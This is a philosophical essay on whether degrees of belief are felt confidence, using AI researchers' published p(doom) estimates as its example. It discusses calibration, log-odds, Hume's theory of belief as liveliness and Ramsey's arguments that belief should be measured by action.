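# Degree of belief as felt confidence: introspection, calibration and p(doom)

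## Degrees of belief, felt confidence and p(doom)

A degree of belief is how strongly a person holds that something is true. Someone may believe both that the sun will rise tomorrow and that they will go to the gym this evening, but be much surer of the sunrise. Philosophers and statisticians call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence and represent it by a number from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (certain). People have long disagreed about what this number measures. Some have taken it to measure a feeling of confidence, while others look to what the person would do. The dispute now has practical importance because AI researchers publish their credences in human extinction, and it is far from clear what those numbers measure.

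In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk (2026) quotes the post in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and complains that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. A slightly simpler case is a researcher who, when asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, says "10%" and means it. What fact about the researcher makes 10% the right report, rather than 5% or 20%?

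When a researcher reports a p(doom) of 10%, the report can be faithful to their opinion even if the opinion is badly mistaken, so what makes it faithful can't be a fact about AI. It might be how likely the catastrophe feels to the researcher, how they are disposed to act with money or a career at stake, or a judgement about the evidence that they reached by argument and without much feeling. Or there may be no such fact, because the researcher may have nothing more definite in mind than "unlikely, but nowhere near negligible", and 10% is a round number that fits.

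### Credence, odds and log-odds

Early theorists mostly treated credences as exact numbers that obey the laws of probability, and were often vague about whether real people had any. Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence* describes a shift since then towards treating credence as something close to ordinary confidence, which real people have and which can be fuzzy or incoherent. A textbook chapter, *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, borrows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between classifying (she believes it), comparing (she is more confident of this than of that) and quantifying (she is 90% confident). A person may be able to compare without being able to quantify. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls any guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe a wild one, yet thinks the catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

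A numerical degree of belief can be expressed as a probability, as odds or as log-odds. The odds on a proposition with probability p are p/(1 − p), the ratio of the chance that it is true to the chance that it is false. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here the natural logarithm.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
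| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |

On the probability scale, the step from 50% to 10% looks huge, while the step from 1% to 0.01% looks negligible because it is less than one percentage point. On the log-odds scale, the second step is about twice the size of the first. The log-odds scale is the natural one for thinking about evidence, because Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, becomes addition on it. Suppose a researcher learns something that is ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That adds 2.30 to their log-odds wherever they began. It would move someone from 0.01% to about 0.1%, from 1% to about 9%, or from 10% to about 53%. So it matters a good deal whether somebody who says "1%" could just as well have said "0.01%", even though they may think "very unlikely" in either case.

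### p(doom) and its spread

The researcher's number is usually called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Estimates also differ in their deadlines and conditions. Hubinger's figure covers ten years. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, gave 10–20% in August 2026. Roman Yampolskiy,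 who works on AI safety, has said 99.99%.

Estimates of p(doom) vary widely even when everyone in a survey answers the same question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that in 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70%. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a meeting for leaders in existential risk answered a similar question about the period before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives their median as 25% and their range as 5–95%. The wording still left room for interpretation, as one respondent put extinction itself below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment a significant possibility. *Views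 on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median of about 50% before the event.

Much of the gap between these groups is probably due to selection, since people who already think the risk is large are more likely to work on it or to spend an evening hearing about it. But selection doesn't explain the spread within each group, and differences at the low end are larger than they look in percentages. One reader of the February survey compared it with the results of an earlier forecasting tournament, in which subject experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The 5th percentile of their answers was just under one in a million and the 95th was 37%, a difference of more than 13 units of log-odds. Those figures exclude seven people who answered exactly zero,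 which has no finite log-odds.

Nobody can yet say which of these people are well calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about one in ten of the events they put at 10% happen. Extinction could happen only once and would leave nobody to record it, so we can't check their estimates of it this way.

The same fact undermines the best-known way of defining credence without mentioning feelings. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey rejected the idea that degrees of belief are strengths of feeling and measured them by how far a person is prepared to act on them. Bets became the standard case. In the version that Jackson states, your credence in p is n if and only if you would pay n units of utility to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if p is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose the researcher is offered a ticket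 that pays $100 if AI kills everyone by 2036. If humanity survives, the ticket pays nothing, and if it doesn't, nobody is left to collect. A researcher at 10% and a researcher at 90% should both refuse to pay a cent for it, and both could sell any number of these tickets without ever having to pay out. The bet can be reversed, so that the researcher takes $90 now and repays $100 if people are still alive at the deadline, which is a fair exchange at a credence of 10%. But this is a loan, and its price will also depend on interest rates and on how much the researcher wants to spend before the deadline. Betting has problems unrelated to extinction, too. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue that a person's credence in a proposition can differ from their credence that it would be true if they bet on it. Jackson retells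 another case, in which a Zen monk believes that Mount Everest stands across the valley but is so indifferent to all outcomes that he has no preferences among bets. Jackson still allows that betting can be a rough guide to credence, but it is hard to use even as a rough guide to p(doom).

### Four answers to "How confident do you feel?"

If bets won't tell us what the 10% means, asking the researcher "How confident do you feel?" may not either, because the question can be understood in several ways. The same honest person could give all of these replies in the same minute without contradiction: "Not very. It probably won't happen." "Very. I've worked on this for years, and 10% is about right." "Fairly, though the next generation of models could change my mind." "I don't feel confident at all. I'm frightened."

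The first reply is about felt likelihood, which is how likely the catastrophe feels to the researcher. The second is about felt certainty, which is how sure the researcher feels that their estimate is right. For example, anyone who understands a fair ten-sided die gives a seven a probability of 10% and is very sure of that figure, but being sure of it doesn't make a seven more likely. Similarly, a researcher could in principle feel quite certain that 10% is the correct p(doom) while putting the odds against a catastrophe at nine to one. Another researcher might also say 10% but feel that the figure was little more than a guess.

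Kauk's study collects something like both quantities, though from language models rather than people. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 models and asked each for a probability and, separately, for lower and upper bounds on it with 90% confidence. The median estimate was 10%. When models reasoned at maximum rather than medium effort, their estimates barely changed, but the upper bound rose by 2.7 percentage points. Kauk says that model outputs are not beliefs, so this is no evidence about anyone's feelings. It does show that a best guess and the uncertainty around it can vary separately in questionnaire answers, and that a survey will miss this uncertainty if it asks only for a best guess.

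The third reply concerns how easily new evidence would move the estimate. This differs from felt certainty, which is an experience, because it is a fact about what would happen, and the person may get it wrong. A 90% interval around a probability blurs the two, since it can be read as "how sure I am" or as "where I might end up after learning more". Someone who picked up 10% from a colleague last week may feel entirely sure of it and still go to 30% after one alarming report. Someone else may feel deeply unsure but stay at 10% for years because nothing they read seems to bear on the question.

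Worry, the fourth, depends on the stakes as well as the odds. *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* points out that ascribing a belief to someone means describing how they take the world to be, without ascribing any particular emotion. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) separates belief from worry in his own case. He writes that he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. Before he had an estimate of the risk, he had resisted thinking about the subject because he feared what he would have to do if he reached an answer. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it.

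Gowers also works out that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, so a 1% risk comes to more than 80 million expected deaths. A researcher who says 1% and lies awake over it has therefore made no mistake about their credence, and doesn't need to raise it to make sense of the worry, because the stakes are enough to explain it. People discussing p(doom) often react to the stakes as well as the probability. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", which it is for a risk of killing everyone, though 10% is not a high probability in general.

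Questions about worry can also make concern look smaller than questions about probability do. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the AI researchers in one survey named extinction as their biggest worry. This is compatible with the 5% median from 2023, because a person can give extinction a probability of 5%, or even 10%, and worry more about something they think is already happening.

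### Three jobs for a feeling

Even once it is clear which feeling is meant, it might be related to the researcher's 10% in more than one way. The feeling might constitute the credence, so that having a credence of 10% would just mean that the catastrophe seems that likely. On this view, a researcher who leaves a frightening film with a stronger sense that doom is near has a higher credence, at least until the feeling wears off.

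Alternatively, the feeling might be how the researcher finds out about the credence, much as a driver learns from a gauge how much fuel is in the tank. The credence itself would then be something else, perhaps a disposition to act. The feeling could be inaccurate, so the researcher in the frightening film example might feel more confident but have the same credence as before.

The feeling's remaining role is as evidence about whether the credence is accurate, which requires it to carry information about AI and not only about the researcher. An experienced nurse's unease about a patient whose test results look normal can be worth acting on if such unease has tended to come before trouble. Whether a researcher's unease about AI is similarly informative depends on where it comes from, and the researcher can't settle that by closer introspection.

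An argument that felt confidence can't do one of these jobs need not rule out the others. Even if Ramsey is right that a credence isn't a feeling, the feeling could still be a gauge of the credence. Conversely, if credences were just feelings, a conspiracy theorist's intense conviction would be a very high credence but still no evidence of a conspiracy. The first two jobs are somewhat related, since if a credence were a feeling, noticing the feeling would be noticing the credence, though putting a number on it would be a further step. The third job doesn't depend on the other two. A researcher who multiplies out a chain of estimates, gets 0.01% and finds that the answer feels wrong may have caught an error in the chain, whatever credences turn out to be.

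In the quarrel over Hubinger's post, Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public takes such numbers for expert estimates, though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a track record of predicting one. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called Hinton's 10–20% "not grounded on science". Both objections are about accuracy, and neither gives a reason to doubt that Hubinger and Hinton hold the opinions they stated, or that they know their own minds. Hinton had conceded much of the point in August, when he told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". He replied to Huang that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific, and that nobody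 would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That is a good reason to take a 10% risk seriously, but to show that the risk is 10%, one would need some reason to think that whatever produced the gut feeling tends to get such things right.

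## Hume's view that belief is the liveliness of an idea

The best-known argument that a belief consists in a feeling comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in the first part of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1739. In his view, being surer that the sun will rise than that you will go to the gym consists in having an idea of the sunrise that strikes the mind with more force than your idea of going to the gym.

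In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, Hume sorts everything in the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations, passions and emotions as they first occur, such as the heat of a fire on the skin. Ideas are the faint copies of impressions that people use in thinking, such as the thought of that heat a day later. Impressions and ideas differ in force and liveliness, which he also calls vivacity.

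Suppose somebody tells Hume that Caesar died in his bed. Hume doesn't believe it, but he understands it, so he must have the same ideas in mind as the speaker. Belief can't be an extra idea, because then Hume and a believer would be thinking of different things and wouldn't be disagreeing. Adding the idea of existence wouldn't make the thought a belief, since for Hume thinking of a thing and thinking of it as existing are the same. He later added that people can combine their ideas as they like, so if belief were an extra idea, they could believe whatever they pleased.

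The difference must therefore lie in how the believer conceives the idea. In 1739 Hume thought that liveliness was the only respect in which an idea could change and still be an idea of the same thing, just as a shade of colour can brighten without becoming another shade. So he defined a belief as "a lively idea related to or associated with a present impression".

The liveliness comes from the present impression. Someone who has always found flames hot sees a flame, and habit carries their mind to the idea of heat. Some of the liveliness of the sight passes to the idea, which makes it a belief. The person needn't weigh any evidence. In Hume's example, a traveller who stops at a river doesn't first recall cases of drowning. Hume accepts the consequence that "all probable reasoning is nothing but a species of sensation", and says that when he prefers one set of arguments to another, he is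 only deciding from his feeling of their influence. He exempts mathematical proof, where he thinks nobody can conceive the opposite of what is proved.

### Dividing and subtracting liveliness

A theory of credence needs degrees of belief, but Hume's definition doesn't mention any. In the Gifford lecture *Hume's Analysis of Belief*, the philosopher H. H. Price points out that Hume's official account treats belief as if it had no degrees, which is strange because force and liveliness obviously have them. Hume introduces degrees of belief a few sections later, when he discusses probability.

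Hume, in *Of the probability of chances*, imagines a die with one figure on four of its sides and another figure on the other two. Call them a circle and a cross. Anyone about to throw the die will lean towards the circle, and Hume wants to know why. He won't accept the answer that the circle is more likely. In this case "more likely" just means that more sides have a circle on them, and what needs explaining is how a larger number of sides produces belief. His own explanation has four steps:

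1. Habit carries the thrower's mind from the die leaving the box to the die lying on the table with one side up. This impulse has its full strength, because the thrower has no doubt that some side will come up.
2. Nothing favours any particular side, so the impulse splits into six equal parts.
3. The thrower is interested in the figures and not the sides. The four parts that lead to a circle join into one livelier idea with 4/6 of the original force, and the two that lead to a cross join into an idea with 2/6.
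4. The circle and the cross can't both come up, so the weaker idea destroys as much of the stronger one as its own force allows. That leaves 4/6 − 2/6, or a third of the original force, on the circle.

The thrower has a weak belief that the circle will come up. *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* stresses that this is very different from the modern view, in which the thrower would believe that the circle has a probability of 2/3. For Hume, the belief is only that the circle will come up, and the 2/3 affects just how strongly the thrower holds it. On this reading, the thrower does not believe to any degree that the cross will come up.

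In *Of the probability of causes*, Hume applies the same mechanism to causes that sometimes fail. Suppose that in long experience nineteen out of every twenty ships that go to sea have returned. If twenty ships are leaving port now, an observer can picture nineteen coming home and one sinking. But a single ship will either return or not, so the remembered returns combine into one image of it arriving. Each return makes the image livelier, which Hume compares to a further stroke of the pencil that strengthens the colours without enlarging the figure. The remembered losses reduce its liveliness. Hume thinks that mixed experience can also weaken a habit directly, without reflection, but that this happens less often.

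In *Early Modern Philosophy*, Falkenstein derives a formula from this. If m past cases went one way and n went the other, the strength of the belief is (m − n)/(m + n).

| Case | Probability | Strength of belief |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 ships return | 50% | 0 |
| 4 of 6 sides have a circle | 67% | 0.33 |
| 15 of 20 ships return | 75% | 0.5 |
| 19 of 20 ships return | 95% | 0.9 |

In terms of the probability p, this is 2p − 1, so belief weakens twice as fast as the probability falls. Falkenstein thinks this is right, because people ought to suspend judgement at even odds, where the formula gives zero.

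This account has odd results for somebody who thinks an event unlikely. A researcher with a p(doom) of 10% would have a belief of strength 0.8 that humanity will survive, and no belief in the catastrophe. Moving from 10% to 1% would strengthen the belief in survival by 0.18, but moving from 1% to 0.01% would strengthen it by only 0.02, although the second step is about twice as large in log-odds. Falkenstein thinks the less likely outcome keeps enough liveliness to seem a real possibility and not a fantasy, but the subtraction in the fourth step, taken literally, seems to leave it none.

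### A number or a ranking?

The formula seems to give every belief a number, and Hume is committed to something like this, since he says that the liveliness of an idea is always proportional to the impulse behind it. But the numbers all come from counting the sides of a die or the voyages of ships, and nobody arrives at 0.9 by attending to how lively the thought of a ship's return is.

Hume comes close to conceding this. If there are 10,001 chances on one side and 10,000 on the other, people prefer the side with 10,001, though he says they can't detect the difference in liveliness. (The belief would have a strength of 0.00005 by Falkenstein's formula.) He explains the preference by comparing it with desire. People can feel that three guineas excite them more than two. They form a general rule from such cases that a larger sum excites more, and they apply it to 1,000 guineas and 999, where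 they feel no difference.

This is sensible psychology, but it is a problem for Hume's theory. If a belief is the liveliness of an idea, then either there are differences in liveliness that nobody can feel, or people prefer 10,001 because of arithmetic and a rule, and feeling plays no part. The second seems much more plausible to me as an account of what people do, and it means that the smallest differences between credences aren't differences in feeling.

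Feeling can still supply a rough ranking. Hume puts memory at the top, then inference from unbroken experience, then various weaker grounds, and he remarks that degrees of evidence are easier to distinguish when they are far apart. Even this ranking may mix probability with the amount of evidence. The formula gives the same strength of belief for 19 returns out of 20 as for 190 out of 200, but Hume also says that a habit gains force with each new instance, so the longer record should produce the livelier idea. Liveliness would then depend on both how likely the return is and how much experience supports the estimate, and a person couldn't tell from the feeling alone which had changed.

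There are no past AI catastrophes to count, as there are past voyages. Hume allows for reasoning by analogy, in which past cases lose force as they become less like the present one, but he gives no rule for how much they lose. Price doubts more broadly that Hume's theory fits cases like this. He thinks it fits automatic beliefs, as when someone hears a bark and at once believes there is a dog outside, but not the belief of a scholar who decides after half a lifetime of study that Homer really existed. The scholar may be looking at a wastepaper basket at the time, and this present impression has nothing to do with the belief. Most researchers' opinions about AI risk are presumably more like the scholar's. Price grants that Homer's existence may feel different to the scholar once the question is settled, so he objects only to the role Hume gives the present impression.

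### The vivid novel and the dull history

Hume tests his definition on two people who read the same book, one as a romance and the other as a true history. Both get the same ideas in the same order, but he thinks the reader who believes the book has livelier ideas of the events, cares more about the characters and even pictures their faces. Price says that Hume was a historian and a tough-minded lowland Scot, and that a more flighty reader might react the opposite way.

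The test is also too easy, because it compares two readers of the same book. If belief is liveliness, a believed idea should be livelier than an imagined one even when their subjects differ, and often it isn't. Jacovides (2024), in *Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief*, compares a gripping novel with a list of purchases from a land registry, and the thought of Dracula biting Lucy with the belief that Dover is the capital of Delaware. The novel and the Dracula scene produce much more vivid images, but readers don't believe them.

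Hume's partial answer in 1739 was that a poet in the heat of composition has "a counterfeit belief", which the least reflection dispels. This kept poetry and belief on a single scale, with poetry slightly lower. He gave up this answer in the Appendix, which he published with the last part of the *Treatise* in 1740. There he says that a poem may show its object in livelier colours than a history does, but that its ideas still feel less firm and solid than ideas we believe. He also withdraws the claim that two ideas of the same object can differ only in force and vivacity, and says it would have been nearer the truth to say that they differ in feeling.

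Hume thus treats belief as a distinctive feeling that needn't involve bright imagery, much like the feeling of conviction that some recent philosophers defend. He tries calling it "solidity", "firmness" and "steadiness", but admits that he can't explain it perfectly and says that its proper name is "belief".

Jacovides argues that poetry changed Hume's mind. Jacovides separates two kinds of vivacity in the revised theory, phenomenological vivacity (the brightness of mental imagery) and doxastic vivacity (the feeling of belief). Each comes in degrees, and either can be strong while the other is weak. Martin Bell instead traces the revision to the problem that resemblance and nearness also enliven ideas, though Hume holds that only causation produces belief. Jacovides replies that Hume had already discussed this in 1739 and counted it in his favour, citing pilgrims whose faith grows firmer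 once they have seen Mecca or the Holy Land. Hume also rewrote the paragraph on poetry, which is good evidence for Jacovides's explanation.

The revision deals with Dracula, but Jacovides worries that it makes the theory trivial, since it now explains belief by a feeling that Hume can identify only as the feeling of believing. Hume also argues in the Appendix that belief isn't a separate impression attached to an idea, because someone who sees a pair of legs and infers the rest of the person notices no distinct impression of belief. Jacovides observes that this argument counts equally against Hume's own view that belief is a distinctive feeling inside the idea. If people can believe that the legs belong to somebody without feeling anything in particular, then belief doesn't require a feeling of either kind.

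The arithmetic of the die could still work after this change, with firmness in place of brightness. Some scholars doubt that Hume was still entitled to say that liveliness passes from impressions to beliefs. Jacovides thinks he was, because impressions also have doxastic vivacity and can transmit it. But Hume is less specific about the mechanism in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He returns to the die and says only that the mind meets the more common figure more often as it runs through the possibilities, and that this produces the sentiment of belief "by an inexplicable contrivance of nature".

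"Force" and "firmness" can also be taken literally, in which case, Price notes, they describe what a thing can do or resist. Hume himself says that belief makes ideas govern our actions, though he seems to have regarded this influence as an effect of the feeling. One could instead say that the influence is the belief and the feeling is optional, roughly as Ramsey did in 1926.

### The drunkard and other unphilosophical probabilities

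Hume knew that liveliness can mislead. Under the heading "unphilosophical probability", he describes a drunkard who sees a companion die of drink and for some time dreads the same fate. As the memory fades, the drunkard feels secure again and the danger seems "less certain and real", although he has learned nothing new about alcohol. Hume says that philosophers refuse to accept that an argument can change in force over a month, but that in practice it does.

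If belief is liveliness, the drunkard's credence itself fell as the memory faded, and so did the credence of the researcher whose fear wore off after a frightening film. The evidence stayed the same, so the earlier and later credences can't both have been good responses to it.

Liveliness can also fall short of the evidence. Hume observes that conviction fades over a long chain of argument, even when every link is infallible. So a short argument may convince somebody more than a long one that is better supported. Multiplying probabilities doesn't explain this fading, because infallible links would each have a probability of 1. Hume thinks conviction fades less when the steps are alike and the mind moves easily along them, which anticipates later experiments on ease of processing.

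Hume's remedy is to correct the feeling with general rules drawn from wider experience. A man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage trembles at the drop, though he knows the iron will hold. His imagination responds to the height, which in the past has gone with falling, but he can judge that he is safe by using a rule that separates relevant circumstances from accidental ones. Hume says that such rules also keep people from believing an idea more firmly every time it becomes livelier, much as people judge an object to be the same size at twenty feet as at ten.

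This is hard to reconcile with the claim that belief is liveliness, because someone who follows the advice will reach a judgement that departs from the liveliness they feel. Hume assigns the corrected opinion to the judgement and the uncorrected one to the imagination, but he holds that both come from custom, and he grants that sceptics may enjoy the apparent contradiction. A drunkard who followed the rule would consider how many of all the heavy drinkers they had known died of drinking, without giving extra weight to the most recent death.

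## Ramsey's arguments against measuring belief by feeling

Hume wanted people to correct their feelings with general rules, but he still held that the strength of a belief is the strength of a feeling. Ramsey (1926) rejected that view in *Truth and Probability*, which was published in 1931, a year after his death. The essay is about what he called the logic of partial belief, which asks which degrees of belief are consistent with one another. Ramsey thought this logic needed some psychology to start from, because it is no use telling people to believe something to degree 2/3 if nobody can explain what such a belief would be.

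Ramsey attacks the view that people can perceive how strongly they believe something because a belief comes with a feeling whose intensity is the degree of belief. He calls this a "belief-feeling" or "feeling of conviction". On this view, a p(doom) of 10% would measure a researcher's rather faint feeling of conviction that the catastrophe will happen. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, finds it surprising that Ramsey doesn't mention Hume here, since Ramsey admired him. Hume placed the liveliness of a belief in the idea itself rather than in a separate feeling, but most of what Ramsey says counts against Hume's version too.

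### Putting numbers on a feeling

Ramsey objects that it isn't easy to assign numbers to the intensities of feelings. To measure beliefs, he says, one must put them in order and then assign them numbers in a meaningful way. Three numbers are easy to assign: 1 for full belief, 0 for full belief in the opposite, and 1/2 for equal belief in a proposition and its opposite. It is much harder to say what makes a belief two-thirds of certainty, or twice as strong as another.

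Physicists can add lengths by laying objects end to end. Two rods laid this way have a combined length equal to the sum of their individual lengths, so "twice as long" has a definite meaning. Mohs' scale of hardness has no such method of addition. It gives diamond 10 and the next hardest mineral 9, but 50 and 12 would preserve the order just as well. Numbers for felt conviction look more like the numbers for hardness. A researcher may feel that an AI catastrophe is less likely than a nuclear war and more likely than an asteroid strike, but there is no obvious way to add these feelings together.

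Ramsey says only that the difficulty of assigning numbers to feelings would make the view "very inconvenient". He is right to claim no more, because belief could consist in a feeling of conviction even if that feeling were hard to measure. Credences would then have an order but no meaningful numbers, and a p(doom) of "10%" would only give the catastrophe's place in a ranking. Ramsey can't accept that, because a theory about when to be two-thirds certain is meaningless if "two-thirds of certainty" means nothing. Someone less committed to the theory could accept it.

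### Certainty without much feeling

Ramsey also thinks the view is plainly false, because people often have practically no feeling about the things they believe most strongly. He writes that "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted." Someone who sits on a familiar chair is certain that it will hold, and feels nothing about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Frank Ramsey* treats this as his definitive reason, ahead of the difficulty of measurement.

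Ramsey's objection works well against the claim that a belief is a feeling someone has at the time. It is weaker against a dispositional version, such as the philosopher Declan Smithies's, on which believing something strongly means being disposed to feel convinced of it when the question comes up. Someone who feels nothing about a belief now might feel quite sure of it if a friend asked. Ramsey cannot easily object to dispositions, because he relies on them himself. He says he is concerned with beliefs like his belief that the Earth is round, which he rarely thinks about but which would guide his actions wherever it mattered. If a disposition to act can count as a belief while it is not being used, a disposition to feel presumably could too.

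If degree of belief were the intensity of a feeling, the feeling would have to occur whenever the question came up, and its strength would have to match the belief. Most people, if asked whether the Earth is round, would probably say yes at once and feel very little. The same people might feel strongly about a conclusion they had worked out with great effort, even if they gave it a probability of only 90%. Part of the trouble is that "feeling strongly" can mean either feeling sure or being emotionally stirred, and few people are stirred by the shape of the Earth. A defender of the view could reply that calm assurance is the most intense form of feeling sure. That may be right, but then this intensity isn't much like the loudness of a sound, and it is harder to see how anyone would measure it.

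Ramsey's observation that people feel little about what they take for granted is also a problem for using feeling to measure credence. A researcher who notices no feeling of conviction about an AI catastrophe may be nearly certain that it won't happen, may have taken for granted for years that it will, or may never have considered it. A lack of feeling therefore does little to distinguish very low credence from very high credence. The observation has less bearing on a researcher at 10% or 30% who is still considering the question, because that researcher isn't taking the answer for granted.

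Ramsey has a more direct objection to measuring belief by feeling. When he asks himself how believing more firmly differs from believing less firmly, he can't recognise any feeling that is stronger in one case than in the other. If other people are like him, feeling can neither constitute degrees of belief nor reveal them, because it doesn't vary with them.

Ramsey had used a similar argument a few pages earlier against the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that people can sometimes perceive relations of probability between propositions. Ramsey said that he perceived none. He suspected that nobody else did either, because people agreed so little about which relation held between even the simplest pairs, such as "This is red" and "That is blue". He has no such evidence about feelings of conviction, and disagreement wouldn't prove much there, since people may feel differently. It is hard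 to say whether Hume, who looked inward and found a feeling that came in degrees, was a better observer than Ramsey, who didn't find one. The exception is very small differences, which Hume admitted that nobody can feel.

### Measuring a belief by its effects

Ramsey instead takes the degree of a belief to be a causal property of it, roughly how far the believer is prepared to act on it. Bertrand Russell had recently rejected the idea that beliefs differ from other thoughts in their effects on action, partly because people believe many things without acting on them. Ramsey replies that a belief only has to be something that would lead to action in the right circumstances, just as arsenic is poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it, even if no one ever does. Russell also argued that two states can't differ in their effects unless they differ in themselves. Ramsey grants this, but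 says that the inner difference may be unknown, while the difference in effects is easy to observe and is what people want to talk about.

Ramsey compares belief to electric current. Experimenters found that a wire connecting plates of zinc and copper in acid deflected a nearby magnetic needle, and they said the wire carried a larger current when the needle moved further. They observed and measured the current's effects but could only guess what the current was. Ramsey thinks we can likewise measure how far a person would act on a belief without knowing what in the person produces the action.

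Suppes replies by citing the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who admitted that nobody yet knew whether a current was a flow of some real substance, but thought a complete theory would have to find out. Suppes argues that an account of belief that stops at its effects leaves belief as an unknown cause and doesn't explain how people tell their beliefs from their fancies. The criticism is fair, though Ramsey had already said that the cause was unknown. The analogy's more important limitation here is that physicists did eventually find out what a current is, and psychologists might find that what moves people to act is a feeling. The analogy therefore supports measuring beliefs before their cause is known, but it doesn't give us reason to expect the cause to be something other than a feeling.

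Ramsey considers the objection that people know how strongly they believe things, and could know this only by measuring their beliefs through introspection. He answers that when people judge how strongly they believe something, they are often really judging what they would do. For example, someone who wonders how sure they are that they locked the front door may think about whether they would go back to check. The objector can reply that people can predict what they would do only by observing the feeling that would make them do it. Ramsey doubts this too, because whatever determines how people would act might also give them a correct opinion about how they would act, without ever becoming conscious.

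Ramsey offers no evidence that people judge how strongly they believe something by asking how they would act. He doesn't need much, because the objector claimed that feeling was the only way to know, and a second possible way is enough to answer that. But people may still use a feeling as a gauge, and the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci has since defended introspection as a source of knowledge about degrees of belief. Ramsey's method is also harder to apply to p(doom) than to a belief about a front door. Researchers can ask themselves whether the risk would make them change jobs or stop paying into a pension, but the answer will depend on what they want as well as on what they believe.

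### Just noticeable differences

Ramsey then argues that even if he is wrong and people can measure their beliefs by introspection, they wouldn't be measuring the kind of belief that probability theory deals with.

The argument depends on how psychologists measured sensations. Gustav Fechner, who founded the field in the nineteenth century, built his scale from just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. If a listener can detect ten increases between a quiet sound and a louder one, the louder sound is ten units higher on the scale. Ramsey assumes feelings have no other units. He compares raising a degree of belief from 1/3 to 1/2 with raising it from 2/3 to 5/6. Both are increases of 1/6, but he sees no reason to think they contain the same number of just noticeable differences, or that a scale built from such differences would have any simple relation to probability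 theory.

The example becomes more definite if we compare the same steps in natural log-odds.

| Step | Change in probability | Log-odds before and after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/6 | −0.69 to 0 | 0.69 |
| 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.69 to 1.61 | 0.92 |
| 5/6 to 1 | 1/6 | 1.61 to infinity | infinite |

Suppose that felt conviction follows log-odds, so that equal changes in log-odds contain equal numbers of just noticeable differences. The step from 2/3 to 5/6 would then contain about a third more of them than the step from 1/3 to 1/2. Someone who assumes that equal changes in feeling are equal changes in probability might learn what a rise of 1/6 feels like when their credence goes from 1/3 to 1/2. If they later start from 2/3 and feel the same increase, they will report 5/6, or 83%. But their log-odds will have risen by only 0.69, to 1.39, which is a credence of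 80%.

If conviction followed probability instead, someone who read it as log-odds would make the opposite mistake and report 80% for a credence of 83%. An error of three percentage points is small, but the two scales diverge sharply near certainty. If the feeling followed probability, going from 5/6 to full belief would take as many noticeable steps as going from 2/3 to 5/6, but if it followed log-odds, no finite number of steps would reach full belief.

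This is a strong argument against saying that the intensity of a feeling is itself a probability. But Ramsey overstates it when he says that the probability scale is "in no way related" to the measurement of an introspected feeling. He has shown only that nobody had found a relation. A feeling that followed log-odds would have quite a simple relation to probability theory. Feeling could still be used to measure belief, because anyone who knew the rule could convert the feeling into a probability, much as one can read a thermometer with unevenly spaced marks.

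To find the rule, somebody would have to compare people's feelings with credences measured in some other way, for example by offering bets, and the numbers would then come from the bets. This seems to me the hardest part of Ramsey's argument to answer. Even if a credence is a feeling, or a feeling reveals it, just noticeable differences in that feeling don't determine which intensity corresponds to a credence of 10%.

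### Other units for feelings

It was already doubtful in 1926 that just noticeable differences were the only possible units. In 1921 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a former student at Cambridge, had published a theory of measurement that took account of thresholds and covered sensations such as loudness. Suppes calls Ramsey's rejection of threshold measurement "mistaken and not well thought out", and notes that Zoltan Domotor and John Stelzer later worked out a theory of subjective probability with thresholds. Wiener's theory is a good answer to the complaint that feelings are hard to measure in numbers, but it doesn't answer the interval example, because there Ramsey had granted that feelings have a measurable degree and asked how that degree was related to probability.

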